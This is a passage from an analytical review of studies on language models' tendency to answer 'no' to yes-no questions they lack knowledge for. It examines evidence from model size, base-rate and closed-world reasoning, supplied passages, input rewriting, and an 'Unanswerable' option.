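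Recognition might partly explain the higher share of "no" answers. When a model knows that a film director is Austrian, a question containing the word "Austria" matches the answer it would have given, and it may accept a match more easily than it rejects a mismatch. If it knows nothing about the director, neither "Austria" nor "United States" matches anything, and it may treat the lack of a match as a reason for "no". The answer would then reflect a judgement about the claim rather than a preference for the word "no". A model's average lean toward "yes" or "no" isn't enough to tell whether this happens. It would help to measure the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for each item and check whether they depend on how familiar the names are.

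### What counts as not knowing

Song and colleagues' explanation also depends on their three groups separating what a model knows from what it doesn't. For several reasons, the groups probably do this only roughly.

A model that can answer a question by reasoning may be unable to answer it immediately. The sorting allowed reasoning, but the basic yes-no test didn't. This difference matters most for questions that combine several facts. Qwen correctly answered the open form of 88 MuSiQue questions that became positive items, but it accepted only 21 of those answers when asked to confirm them with "Yes" or "No". It rejected 87 of the 89 false claims in the same group. Its lean of 0.739 on these known items is larger than GPT-4o's on any group of absent items.

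This makes it harder to divide facts neatly into those the model knows and those it lacks, but it doesn't necessarily count against the idea that ignorance leads to "no". If Qwen needed several steps to reach an answer, it may have effectively lacked that answer when it had to reply in one word.

The wrongly known group probably also includes many questions the model doesn't know the answer to. On the MuSiQue questions, Llama gave 1,335 wrong answers and called 660 questions unanswerable, while GPT-4o gave 596 wrong answers and called 1,030 unanswerable. Llama is unlikely to have more than twice as many firm false beliefs about these questions as GPT-4o, so it may just guess more often when it doesn't know.

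GPT-4o's answers on wrongly known HotpotQA items also suggest guessing. If it had kept to its earlier wrong answers, it would have said "no" every time, but its lean was only 0.002. About half the time, it accepted a claim that contradicted its earlier answer, and it was right more often than chance. Seeing the correct answer may have helped it, or it may never have firmly held the wrong one.

*TruthRL* (2025) defines missing knowledge without relying on the model to report it. It samples 256 answers to a question and counts the question as outside the model's knowledge if none is correct. This definition would move many of Llama's wrong guesses into the absent group. It would also move some consistent mistakes there, since a model can give the same wrong answer all 256 times.

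"Says it doesn't know" would be a more accurate name for the "absent" group, because a model may have relevant knowledge about some of these items. GPT-4o scored 87% on TriviaQA questions it had called unanswerable, far higher than one would expect from a model with no relevant knowledge. It may have known enough to recognise an answer but not enough to offer one. GPT-4o had also made up the false answers, so they may have been too easy for it to spot. Llama did about as well in the option format on its absent PubMedQA items, with a weighted F1 of 0.864.

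On the yes-no datasets, requiring a stable answer probably removed many questions that a model couldn't answer. Song and colleagues had a good reason to require one, since an answer that changes with the order of the options is a poor guide to what a model knows. But *Second Guess* (2026) treats a changed answer as a sign of uncertainty. It asks a multiple-choice question twice, adding an "I don't know" option the second time, and counts any change of answer as "I don't know".

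Many questions may have been lost. GPT-4o's three StrategyQA groups contain 1,925 questions in total and Llama's contain 1,123, although both models started from the same training set. Llama's groups are therefore missing at least 802 questions, presumably in most cases because its choice changed. If those questions had counted as absent, the absent group would have been many times larger than its actual 32.

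Those 32 items are 14 true claims and 18 false ones. Llama accepted 1 of the 14 and rejected 15 of the 18, which gives a lean of 0.762. A single different answer to a true claim would change the lean by 0.07. Even with 50 items of each kind, a model that answered at random could easily show a lean of 0.1 in either direction.

The averages in the table give this small group the same weight as Llama's 660 absent items from MuSiQue. This doesn't affect the conclusion much. Weighting each dataset by its number of absent items instead gives an NBS of roughly 0.42 for Llama, 0.31 for Qwen, −0.03 for Mistral and 0.21 for GPT-4o.

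Difficulty is harder to rule out, because questions that a model can't answer may involve rarer names, longer chains of facts or more awkward wording than those it can, and any of these could make "no" more likely. Comparing groups within a dataset reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A stronger test would take questions that one model has the knowledge to answer and another doesn't, and check whether "no" answers depend on the model's knowledge or on the question. Song and colleagues' sorting of questions would allow this comparison, but they don't report one. Another option is to give a model the missing facts, which changes the information it has while keeping the question the same.

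### Larger and smaller models

Song and colleagues also conclude that negative bias is almost unrelated to model size. They point out that Qwen has a clear negative bias and Mistral a weak one, though the two models are about the same size, and that the much larger GPT-4o has a stronger bias than Mistral.

This shows that size alone doesn't determine the bias, but not that size has no effect. Three of the four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so any apparent relationship with size depends on GPT-4o. GPT-4o also comes from a different company and had different training, which could hide an effect of size or create a false one. On absent items, its NBS is smaller than Llama's and Qwen's but larger than Mistral's, so the apparent effect of size depends on which model it is compared with.

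Comparing models of different sizes from the same family is a better test. Bhatt and Ivanova did this with pairs from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families, such as Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.1-70B. The larger model usually spread its answers more evenly. This finding covers all their question types, including multiple choice, so it isn't specific to "no" answers, but it is some evidence that size matters.

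*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* covers more model sizes per family. Its questions test whether one statement follows from another, for example whether someone who "must be at the party" is probably there, and require no stored facts about the world. The table shows each model's lean, with the paper's signs reversed so that positive numbers again mean a lean towards "no".

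| Family | Lean, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B: −0.84; 1.7B: −0.53; 4B: 0.57; 8B: −0.28; 14B: 0.39; 32B: 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 | 270M: −0.16; 1B: −0.74; 4B: −0.19; 12B: 0.02; 27B: −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 | E2B: 0.66; E4B: 0.19; 12B: 0.13; 31B: 0.20 |
| Llama 3 | 3B: 0.51; 8B: −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7B: −0.39; 14B: −0.82; 32B: −0.73 |

A model's size doesn't determine whether it leans toward "yes" or "no". Within the Qwen 3 family, the direction switches three times as the models get larger. But larger models tend to lean less in either direction, except in the DeepSeek-R1 family. This may be partly because larger models usually answer more questions correctly, which limits how far they can lean.

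These results also show that inability doesn't always lead to "no". The smallest Qwen 3 model failed by answering "yes" to almost everything. Llama-3.1-8B leaned strongly towards "no" on Song and colleagues' absent items, but on these logical questions it scored close to chance and hardly favoured either answer. It gave no clear answer to 14% of the logical questions, but this doesn't change the general picture. A model may lean differently when it can't recall a fact than when it can't follow an inference.

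### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way sorting with models released in 2025 or 2026. Studies of newer models have instead found a preference for "no" when knowledge isn't at issue, and cases in which a model that lacks knowledge judges a statement false without using the word "no".

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, moral questions about stories in six languages. They asked each question in opposite wordings, such as whether an action was wrong and whether it was right. A model with no preference for either word should answer "yes" half the time across the two wordings. The preference for "no" averaged 0.11, meaning the models answered "no" about 61% of the time, and every combination of model and language showed this preference. Since the stories contain the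 information needed to judge them, the preference doesn't depend on a missing fact. Whether it grows when a fact is missing remains untested.

*CREATE* (2026) reports a case in which a model rejected a true statement out of ignorance, without using the word "no". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to label statements about people and things "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated". It labelled a true link between the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann "hallucinated", on the grounds that there was no evidence that McPhail existed as a musical artist. Mistakes about obscure names were among its most common errors. A preference for "no" is an unlikely cause, because "hallucinated" is the shorter label and contains no negative word.

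A model can make a similar error when it judges claims against supplied evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026) warns that the model tends to treat a claim the evidence doesn't mention as one the evidence refutes. To prevent this, the paper's prompt includes a separate verdict of "insufficient", a strict rule about when to use it and three worked examples.

Uncertainty can also push models towards "yes". In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), models that take both images and text became more likely to answer "yes" as pairs of wildlife photographs became harder to tell apart. For whale sharks, a measure that is positive when a model favours "no" fell from 2.8 on easy pairs to −0.9 on hard ones. But hard pairs look alike, which is itself a reason to say "yes" if the question is whether both photographs show the same animal.

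## Whether "no" is a reasonable answer to an unknown question

A model that knows nothing about the director of *Hotel By The Hour* may still have a good reason to answer "no" when asked whether the director is Austrian, because most directors aren't. Some of the "no" answers to questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer could therefore be sensible guesses that look like bias only because half the claims on the test are true.

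### Most specific claims are false

The simplest defence of "no" relies on the base rate, which is how often claims of a certain kind are true. It needs four premises:

1. The question has many possible answers, and only one of them is correct.
2. The model has no information that favours one answer over another.
3. Whoever asks "Is it X?" chose X without regard to whether it is correct.
4. A wrong "no" does no more harm than a wrong "yes".

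If a question has ten equally likely answers, "no" is the right reply to "Is it X?" 90% of the time, and a model that knows nothing can't do better. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, notes that the negative facts about a subject generally far outnumber the positive ones. In his example, four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairs, but the teacher teaches the student in only four of them.

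Premise 3 is false on a balanced test, where half of the questions contain the correct answer, however many wrong answers exist. A model that always says "no" therefore gets half of them right, the same as guessing at random. Its answers could still be excusable, because the prompt doesn't include the fact that half the claims are true.

That excuse is weaker for everyday questions, because people often ask "Is it X?" when they already suspect that it is. Suppose people have the right answer in mind 45% of the time and otherwise pick one of ten possible answers at random. X is then correct with probability 0.45 + 0.55/10, or about 0.51, so "yes" is a slightly better guess than "no".

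BoolQ, one of the seven datasets that Song and colleagues used, consists of natural yes-no questions. GPT-4o answered "yes" or "no" to 1,780 of them during the sorting, and the correct answer to 1,108 of these (62%) was "yes". If that is typical of such questions, "yes" is correct more often than "no". Llama and Qwen nevertheless answered "no" to about 90% of the BoolQ questions they had said they couldn't answer.

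A model that reasoned from the number of rival answers should also say "no" more readily to "Is the director from Austria?" than to "Is there a warthog on Broadway?", which has no list of rivals. Whether the models do this depends on whether PubMedQA is included. Without it, only Mistral clearly fits the prediction. On absent items, Mistral's lean towards "no" averages 0.25 over the four short-answer datasets and 0.03 over StrategyQA and BoolQ, compared with 0.63 and 0.78 for Llama, 0.84 and 0.85 for Qwen, and 0.36 and 0.34 for GPT-4o. With PubMedQA, where most of the models leaned towards "yes", all four lean further towards "no" on the short-answer datasets than on the others. The evidence against the base-rate explanation is therefore fairly weak.

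### Taking a missing memory as evidence

*Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (Gentner and Collins, 1981) describes an interview in which a man was quite certain that he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He explained, "It's not something that one would forget." He was making a lack-of-knowledge inference, treating the absence of a memory as evidence that the event had not happened.

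The inference is sound if a true claim would probably have left a memory. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is true before any attempt to remember, and $r$ the chance of remembering it if it is true. If a false claim never produces a memory, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no memory}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

With $p$ = 0.5 and $r$ = 0.6, this is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, so a claim that had an even chance of being true is probably false given the failure to remember it. Unlike the base-rate argument, this one doesn't need true claims to be rare, so it could in principle justify "no" even on a balanced test.

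The result depends heavily on $r$. If the model would have remembered a true claim only 5% of the time, the probability that the claim is true falls from 0.5 to just 0.49. "No" is then only slightly more likely to be correct, but a model that always picks the more probable answer would still say "no" every time.

Gentner and Collins tested whether people make this inference. In their first experiment, 14 students read short scenarios and rated how likely something was on a scale from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, the student's niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but doesn't remember seeing a robin, and the student rated how likely it was that she had seen a robin and forgotten it. In a simpler version, students rated how likely it was that someone who had seen an oriole and a starling had also seen a robin.

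The average rating was 1.26 in the simple versions and −0.78 when the person in the scenario didn't remember the event. The inference was stronger for memorable events. Ratings fell by 3.36 points for events like seeing a robin, but by only 0.71 for less memorable ones like seeing a wren.

The person's knowledge of the subject also mattered. The average rating was −1.46 when an expert didn't remember something, but −0.10, close to undecided, when a novice didn't. The students did not treat a novice's ignorance as much of a reason for "no", and a model asked about an obscure film is probably more like the novice.

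The second experiment, with 14 other students, found a weaker effect. The average fell from 1.73 to 0.76, so the students still thought the events more likely than not. Gentner and Collins had expected the inference to be stronger when the person remembered five similar things rather than two, since this might suggest greater expertise, but it was weaker. Both experiments were small, and because they asked people to judge someone else's memory, they are only indirect evidence about how people treat gaps in their own.

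### Complete and incomplete records

If $r$ is 1, a claim the model has no memory of must be false. Databases often work this way, under what Reiter calls the closed-world assumption. They treat a positive statement as false if they cannot prove it from what they have stored. In his example, an airline's database has no entry saying that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, so one can conclude that the flight doesn't. Reiter stresses that this presumes total knowledge of the subject. An airline can list all its flights, but no language model has stored every fact about films or medicine.

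While building SCHOLAR, a computer program that taught geography through dialogue, Collins, Warnock and colleagues distinguished between complete and incomplete records (*Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, 1975). If a complete catalogue of lunar rocks contains no basalt, "no" is the right answer to whether the astronauts brought any back. But "I don't know" is a better answer to whether the United States has volcanoes if an incomplete geography database lists none there. They warn that someone who says "no" whenever an incomplete record lacks a fact "will simply often be wrong".

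Collins and colleagues didn't rule out "no" in such cases, but they wanted a further reason for it. When SCHOLAR was asked whether São Paulo is a port, it found nothing in its data to settle the question and answered that it didn't know. Collins and colleagues suggest that it could then infer that São Paulo probably isn't a port, because its data lists less important cities as ports and so would have listed São Paulo too if it were one. This is an argument that $r$ is high for São Paulo, and it wouldn't work for a small town.

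People often answer "don't know" rather than "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer a question. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1981 study by Glucksberg and McCloskey on how people decide that they don't know something. In Glucksberg and McCloskey's account, people first search their memory for anything relevant. Someone asked whether Margaret Thatcher uses an electric toothbrush finds nothing and quickly says "don't know". Someone asked whether Kiev is in Ukraine may find relevant facts that don't settle the question, and takes longer to give the same answer. Giving people relevant but uninformative facts did slow their "don't know" answers.

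More recent data fit this account. *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults* reports that "don't know" answers took about 11 seconds on average, while correct and incorrect answers both took about 18. If people decided a claim was false whenever they recalled nothing about it, we wouldn't expect quick "don't know" answers to be so common. But these people were allowed to say that they didn't know, whereas the models had to choose "yes" or "no", so a model's "no" could be a guess rather than a conclusion that the claim is false.

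Hampton and colleagues compared people who had to call statements true or false with people who could also say they weren't sure. Each group had 16 students, who judged the same statements again a week later. On general knowledge, the students with only two options repeated their answers 82% of the time, while the other group repeated their confident answers 90% of the time. Some answers people give under a forced choice evidently don't reflect stable beliefs, and the same may be true of models.

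### When a missing memory is not evidence

The Nixon example works because a handshake that never happened leaves nothing to remember. For many test questions, though, there is a fact to remember whether the answer is "yes" or "no". For example, the director of *Hotel By The Hour* must come from somewhere, even if it isn't Austria.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of recalling the director's country, whatever it is. The chance that it recalls nothing is then 40% whether the director is Austrian or French, so recalling nothing does not change the probability that the director is Austrian. It would lower that probability only if "Austria" were easier to recall than the other possible answers.

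This applies directly to the four short-answer datasets. The model's failure to answer the open question came before GPT-4o wrote the yes-no version, so it can only be weak evidence of whether the claim in that version is true.

The inference can still hold, because a model may recognise an answer that it couldn't produce. If it would recognise most true claims, a claim it doesn't recognise is probably false. GPT-4o seems to have this ability on the TriviaQA questions it had called unanswerable, since it accepted about nine in ten of the true claims in the option format. The inference could justify denying the remaining tenth of the true claims, but not the half that GPT-4o denied in the yes-no format.

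The models also don't follow the pattern that Gentner and Collins found for experts and novices. GPT-4o answered far more of the open MuSiQue questions correctly than Qwen did, so it has better grounds for assuming that it would know a fact if it were true. But Qwen leans much further towards "no" on the MuSiQue questions it couldn't answer (0.971, compared with 0.445 for GPT-4o). The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o probably also recognises more of the true claims, which would reduce its lean. Still, confidence that it would have known the fact can't explain much of Qwen's tendency to answer "no".

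### Two denials that cannot both be right

Both arguments for "no" fail when the question leaves only two possibilities. One example in Song and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o is the question of which film has the younger director, *Life Hits* or *It's In The Air*. GPT-4o has to turn this into two yes-no questions, whether the director of *Life Hits* is younger than the director of *It's In The Air* and whether the reverse is true.

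Suppose a model has no information about the directors of *Life Hits* and *It's In The Air*. It answers "no" when asked whether the director of *Life Hits* is the younger of the two, because it has no memory of this being true. It answers "no" for the same reason when asked whether the director of *It's In The Air* is the younger. Unless the directors were born on the same day, exactly one of these answers is wrong.

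No estimate of the probabilities could justify answering "no" to both questions. If the model gives the first claim a probability of 0.3, it has to give the second 0.7 and answer "yes" to the second question. If it gives both 0.5, "no" is as good a guess as "yes" for either question, but neither base rates nor the missing memory supports it.

Reiter found the same problem in databases. Suppose a database contains only the statement "A or B". The system can prove neither A nor B, so under the closed-world assumption it treats both as false, which contradicts the statement. Reiter shows that such contradictions can't arise in a consistent database if no statement leaves open which of several positive facts is true, but nothing guarantees that real questions meet this condition.

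"No" can be a bad guess when a question is worded negatively, even if there are many possible answers. If someone asks whether the performer of "When The Stars Go Blue" comes from a country other than Norway, base rates favour "yes". If the performer were equally likely to come from any of ten countries, including Norway, "no" would be right only 10% of the time. A model that reasoned soundly about unlikely claims would therefore sometimes answer "yes", unlike one with a fixed habit of saying "no".

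### What the person asking learns

Premise 4 of the base-rate argument, that a wrong "no" does no more harm than a wrong "yes", is also doubtful outside a test. Someone who uses a model to check a claim is likely to take "no" as a finding that the claim is false, and may then reject a true claim.

If one in ten unfamiliar claims is true, a model that answers "no" to all of them is right 90% of the time, but its answers don't help anyone judge whether a particular claim is true. The chance is 10% both before and after the model answers. A lack-of-knowledge inference is more useful, because the model answers "yes" when it recalls the fact, and its "no" lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.29 in the earlier example. That "no" would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Collins and colleagues note that people choose between "no", "probably not", "not really" and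 "I don't know", but a model that has to reply in one word can't make these distinctions.

### What would make it a shortcut

Both arguments justify "no" as a judgement about the claim, and that judgement should affect answers in the option format as well as the yes-no format. The lean in the option format therefore roughly indicates how many of the excess "no" answers these arguments could justify.

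The base-rate argument fits best on absent items in the short-answer datasets. For Qwen, the lean on these items is 0.22 in the option format and 0.84 in the yes-no format, so base rates could account for about a quarter of the yes-no lean. The lack-of-knowledge inference is more plausible on the three yes-no datasets, because if a claim such as the one about the warthog is false, there is nothing to remember. On those datasets, the inference could account for about 40% of Qwen's lean and less than a quarter of Llama's.

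GPT-4o favours the options meaning "yes" on both kinds of dataset, and Llama does so on short-answer questions, so neither argument accounts for any of the lean in those cases. Mistral's lean of 0.25 on short-answer questions is much smaller, and base rates could account for about half of it.

These shares are uncertain. The option format could understate what a model believes, because an awkwardly worded option or a preference for the letter A might outweigh a weak belief that a claim is false. It could also overstate what the model believes, because something other than sound reasoning may make the model lean towards the denial.

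Song and colleagues use "shortcut" for the tendency to answer "no" when knowledge is insufficient. Taken literally, this would include the man who was sure he had never met Nixon. A more useful, narrower definition counts "no" as a shortcut only when a lack of knowledge causes the answer and the answer doesn't depend on how likely the claim is to be true. This excludes sound inferences, which depend on the claim's probability. It also excludes a constant preference for the word "no", which missing knowledge may reveal but doesn't cause.

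To show that a model takes a shortcut under this definition, one would have to find both a gap between the formats on absent items and a preference for "no" that gets stronger when knowledge is missing. Negated questions could help distinguish a shortcut from an inference. A model that had inferred that a performer probably isn't Norwegian should answer "yes" when asked whether the performer comes from a country other than Norway, while a model taking the shortcut should answer "no" again. Song and colleagues didn't ask about their absent items in both forms.

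## How supplied facts and an "I don't know" option change the answers

The surplus of "no" answers is largest where a model lacks the facts, so putting the facts into the prompt should shrink it. Song and colleagues tested this by placing each dataset's text before the question. For MuSiQue they supplied only the paragraphs that contain the necessary facts, and in every dataset they left out questions whose text exceeded 2,048 tokens. These conditions were favourable, since a search engine would often return longer and less relevant text.

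### With the facts in the prompt

The table covers absent items, the ones each model had classified as questions it couldn't answer. Each cell gives the result without the text, then the result with it. Each lean is again an average over the seven datasets.

| Model | Lean, option format | Lean, yes-no format | NBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.154 → −0.019 | 0.546 → 0.166 | 0.35 → 0.09 |
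| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.264 → 0.210 | 0.830 → 0.411 | 0.28 → 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.130 → 0.053 | 0.055 → 0.067 | −0.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.156 → 0.006 | 0.271 → 0.150 | 0.21 → 0.07 |

In the yes-no format, Llama's share of "no" answers fell from about 77% to 58% when relevant text was supplied, Qwen's from 91% to 71% and GPT-4o's from 64% to 58%. The questions stayed the same, so rare names and awkward wording can't be the whole reason these three models said "no" so often without the text. Mistral's lean toward "no" barely changed, and its NBS rose slightly. Song and colleagues write that relevant text reduces the NBS, but on these items it did so for only three of the four models.

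The text also made all four models much more accurate. Weighted F1 in the yes-no format rose from 0.51 to 0.85 for Llama, from 0.43 to 0.73 for Qwen, from 0.55 to 0.79 for Mistral and from 0.58 to 0.84 for GPT-4o. Some of the fall in the lean was inevitable, because fewer mistakes leave less room for one. A more informative measure is whether the remaining mistakes were split more evenly between wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers.

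Supplying the text only slightly changed the share of errors that were wrong "no" answers. That share went from about 94% to 89% for Qwen, from 80% to 78% for Llama, from 67% to 73% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 58% for Mistral. These are rough estimates based on each model's published lean toward "yes" or "no" and its F1 score, assuming that positive and negative items are equally common. Qwen did make fewer errors with the text. It accepted just over half of the true claims, up from about one in ten, and rejected about 94% of the false claims both times.

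Song and colleagues' figures fit two explanations of the remaining errors. The model may have failed to find or combine the facts in the text, so it still lacked the knowledge to answer. Or models may favour "no" whenever they are unsure, whether about something they remember or about a passage they have been given.

The NBS also leaves out much of Qwen's remaining lean. Qwen's lean in the option format hardly changed, so about half of the remaining 0.411 in the yes-no format doesn't depend on writing the word "no". Qwen still has a lean of 0.194 on known items with the text supplied, even though it had already answered the open questions correctly and could read the answers in the text.

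### When the text contradicts the model

Wrongly known items are a harder test, because the text contradicts the model's earlier answer. The question about Jan Francis belongs to this group, and the model answered it correctly with the text. In the yes-no format, the text raised weighted F1 on these items to between 0.69 and 0.75. That is lower than on absent items for every model, so it seems easier to give a model a fact it lacks than to replace one it has wrong.

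Song and colleagues suggest that the conflict between text and memory is not fully resolved. That is plausible, but faulty test questions would produce a similar result. If a question's official answer is wrong or ambiguous, a sensible answer from the model puts the question in the wrongly known group, and supplying the text won't make the model switch to the official answer. Even GPT-4o, choosing between full options with the text supplied, scored only 0.76 on its wrongly known items, compared with 0.90 on absent ones.

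A model that keeps its mistaken answer despite the supplied text could also lean towards "no", because it would answer "no" to the true claim as well as the false one. This lean should also appear in the option format, but with the text supplied, the lean there on wrongly known items is close to zero except for Qwen (0.199). In the yes-no format, it is 0.182 for Llama and 0.346 for Qwen. As far as averages over seven datasets can show, keeping mistaken answers isn't the main source of Llama's remaining "no" answers.

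### Rejecting true statements with the text at hand

The 2024 study that first described the bias included a passage in every prompt. Song and colleagues took 2,290 StrategyQA questions with their passages and wrote two statements for each question, one giving the correct answer and the other the opposite. The model judged each statement in a separate prompt. Both judgments require the same knowledge, so they should be about equally difficult.

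The first figure in each cell of the table is how often the models called a true statement false, and the second is how often they called a false statement true. The last two columns give the results after the model rewrote its own input, a step explained below. The percentages exclude replies that gave no verdict.

| Model | Original text | Rewritten text | Rewritten text and question |
|---|---|---|---|
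| Mistral-7B | 57% / 27% | 57% / 29% | 59% / 24% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 47% / 22% | 40% / 25% | 38% / 21% |
| GPT-4 | 26% / 18% | 30% / 16% | 45% / 10% |

With the original text, all three models rejected true statements more often than they accepted false ones. Mistaken beliefs can't explain the difference, because a model that is wrong about a question should both reject the true statement and accept the false one. A belief that the answer to most questions is "no" can't explain it either, because the true statement gives the answer "No" for some questions and "Yes" for others.

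ChatGPT called 1,068 true statements false, but only 509 false statements true. It must therefore have rejected both the true and the false statement for at least 556 questions, about a quarter of the total. For GPT-4 the minimum is 155. So a model doesn't need to lack stored knowledge to show the bias. These double rejections could come from a preference for the word "False" or from a tendency to reject whatever statement the prompt presents, and the 2024 design doesn't separate the two.

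One published example suggests how a model can come to reject both answers. The question is whether you would hire someone with dyscalculia, a difficulty with arithmetic, for surveying work. The official answer is "no", and the passage mentions that surveyors use geometry and trigonometry. ChatGPT called the statement with the answer "No" false, on the grounds that the passage didn't settle the matter. It also called the statement with the answer "Yes" false, because surveying involves calculations that such a person would probably find hard.

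In the first reply, ChatGPT treated "not proven" as "false". This is much like applying the closed-world assumption, which Reiter described for databases, to a short passage. Song and colleagues speculate that models judge a statement by different criteria depending on whether it affirms or negates the content. ChatGPT gave its reasons after its verdict, though, so those reasons may not have produced the verdict.

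If models do treat a passage this way, that would help explain why some of the lean toward "no" remains in the 2025 study. Many of the questions need an inference that the text doesn't spell out, and a model that answers "yes" only with explicit support will say "no" to true claims even when it has all the facts.

A model's stored knowledge still affects its answers when it is given a passage. Song and colleagues also asked the models the questions without the passages, then grouped the questions by whether the model had answered correctly. The gap between errors on true statements and errors on false ones was wider for questions the model had got wrong. Since incorrect stored knowledge should add equally to both kinds of error, something else must have widened the gap. Perhaps a passage has less influence on a model's answer when it doesn't match what the model has stored.

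The models were also generally more confident when they wrongly rejected a true statement than when they wrongly accepted a false one. GPT-4 made fewer such errors than Mistral, but it was much more overconfident in the ones it made. The same tendencies were weaker on BoolQ, which is easier.

### Rewriting the input

Song and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by having each model rewrite its input in two stages. The model first split the question into smaller ones, extracted the facts relevant to each from the passage, and arranged them into a shorter text. It then rephrased the original question several times and answered each version in turn, with access to its previous answers.

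They conclude that both kinds of rewriting are effective against false negatives, but their counts support this only for ChatGPT. Its rejections of true statements fell from 47% to 38%, while its errors on false statements hardly changed. Mistral's rejections fell from 1,052 to 876, but only because it gave no verdict on 792 true statements, up from 429. Its error rate on the statements it did judge rose slightly.

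GPT-4 got much worse, rejecting 45% of true statements after both stages. Song and colleagues noticed that it often extracted nothing from the passage or replied that there was no information related to the question. It then seems to have treated the missing information as evidence that the statement was false, as ChatGPT did with the surveyor.

Even ChatGPT's improvement looks smaller on the original questions than on the statements. Its wrong "false" answers fell from 614 to 435, but its wrong "true" answers rose from 77 to 228. Total errors fell only from 691 to 663, so rewriting mainly replaced some wrong "false" answers with wrong "true" ones.

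### Allowing "I don't know"

The tests so far gave models no way to indicate that they were guessing. Song and colleagues therefore repeated their 2025 tests with "Unanswerable" as an allowed reply and counted how many of the earlier answers changed to it. The table gives the results for yes-no questions asked without any supporting text.

| Model | Items | Wrong "no" withdrawn | Correct "no" withdrawn | Correct "yes" withdrawn | Wrong "yes" withdrawn |
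|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Absent | 79% | 78% | 43% | 67% |
| | Known | 31% | 25% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absent | 94% | 94% | 30% | 46% |
| | Known | 69% | 60% | 9% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | Absent | 41% | 37% | 14% | 16% |
| | Known | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | Absent | 62% | 55% | 34% | 44% |
| | Known | 16% | 7% | 3% | 8% |

On absent items, every model withdrew "no" answers more readily than "yes" answers. Across both formats and all three groups of items, this pattern holds in 44 of the 48 comparisons in Song and colleagues' table, although they say it held in all cases. One comparison is a tie. The three exceptions are GPT-4o on known negative items, in both formats, and Llama on known positive items in the option format, where it withdrew almost no answers.

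As a result, the lean on absent items in the yes-no format dropped from 0.546 to 0.053 for Llama, from 0.830 to −0.034 for Qwen, from 0.271 to −0.002 for GPT-4o and from 0.055 to −0.133 for Mistral. A lean can disappear without a model accepting any more true claims, so these changes don't necessarily mean the problem is fixed.

Suppose a model answers "no" to 90 of 100 true claims and to 90 of 100 false ones, and "yes" to the rest. It is right about 10 true claims and 90 false ones, so its lean is 0.8. Once it may also answer "Unanswerable", it changes 80 of its 90 "no" answers in each group to "Unanswerable". It is now right about 10 claims in each group, so its lean is 0, but it still answers "yes" to only the same 10 true claims.

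Qwen's answers changed in a similar way. Going by the shares in the table, "Unanswerable" replaced roughly nine in ten of its answers on absent items, compared with about seven in ten for Llama, half for GPT-4o and a quarter for Mistral. For someone checking a claim, "Unanswerable" is better than an unfounded "no" because it doesn't suggest that the claim is false. But the model is no better at recognising true claims.

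### What the option costs

The option also removes correct answers that the model had the knowledge to give. On known items, Qwen withdrew 60% of its correct "no" answers but only 9% of its correct "yes" answers. Its lean on these items fell from 0.335 to −0.249. The published figures only make sense if a withdrawn answer counts as a miss. The lean turned negative because Qwen's misses were now mostly withdrawn "no" answers, not because Qwen now says "yes" too often.

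Llama withdrew a quarter of its correct "no" answers on known items, Mistral a tenth and GPT-4o 7%. Of the four models, only GPT-4o was clearly selective, withdrawing wrong "no" answers more than twice as often as correct ones. Mistral withdrew correct ones more often than wrong ones.

The shares of withdrawn answers measure this loss better than the weighted F1 scores that Song and colleagues report. Those scores cover only the questions a model answered "yes" or "no", so they don't count withdrawn correct answers as errors. Song and colleagues say the loss lowers weighted F1 on known items, but in their table the score falls in only 2 of 8 cases without a text and in 3 of 8 with one.

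They also report that the option lowers the NBS in most cases. Without a text, it does so in 9 of 12 comparisons, and the exceptions are all Mistral's. But with a text and no written reasoning, the NBS rises in 8 of 12. For example, GPT-4o's NBS on absent items rises from 0.07 to 0.12, although its lean in the yes-no format halves from 0.150 to 0.075. The NBS rises because the lean in the option format falls by more, from 0.006 to −0.161. Anyone using the NBS to decide whether to offer the option would draw the wrong conclusion in this case.

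### Were the "no" answers hidden ignorance?

The withdrawn "no" answers are weak evidence that "no" meant "I don't know" all along. Items are in the absent group because the model had already answered that it didn't know, so it is unsurprising that it gives that answer again when allowed to. The published example of such a change, Llama's answer to a question about a protein and colorectal cancer, comes from PubMedQA. For that dataset, Song and colleagues had added to the absent group questions that the model labeled unanswerable without reasoning first, a selection method very close to the test itself.

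The way the items were chosen doesn't explain the difference between "yes" and "no", however. Both kinds of answer on absent items come from questions the model had said it couldn't answer, yet Qwen withdrew 94% of one kind and between 30% and 46% of the other. Llama withdrew 43% of its correct "yes" answers and 67% of its wrong ones, so its "yes" answers seem to depend partly on recognising something. It withdrew 78% of its correct "no" answers and 79% of its wrong ones, so these look like a default that doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

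The option format complicates the idea that a "no" hides an awareness of not knowing. If it does, the model should also switch to "Unanswerable" when it has picked the option that means "no". GPT-4o and Mistral switched at similar rates in the two formats, but Llama switched for only 10% to 12% of these choices, against almost 80% in the yes-no format. The questions and the permission to abstain were the same, so at least for Llama, answering "Unanswerable" depends on more than what the model knows.

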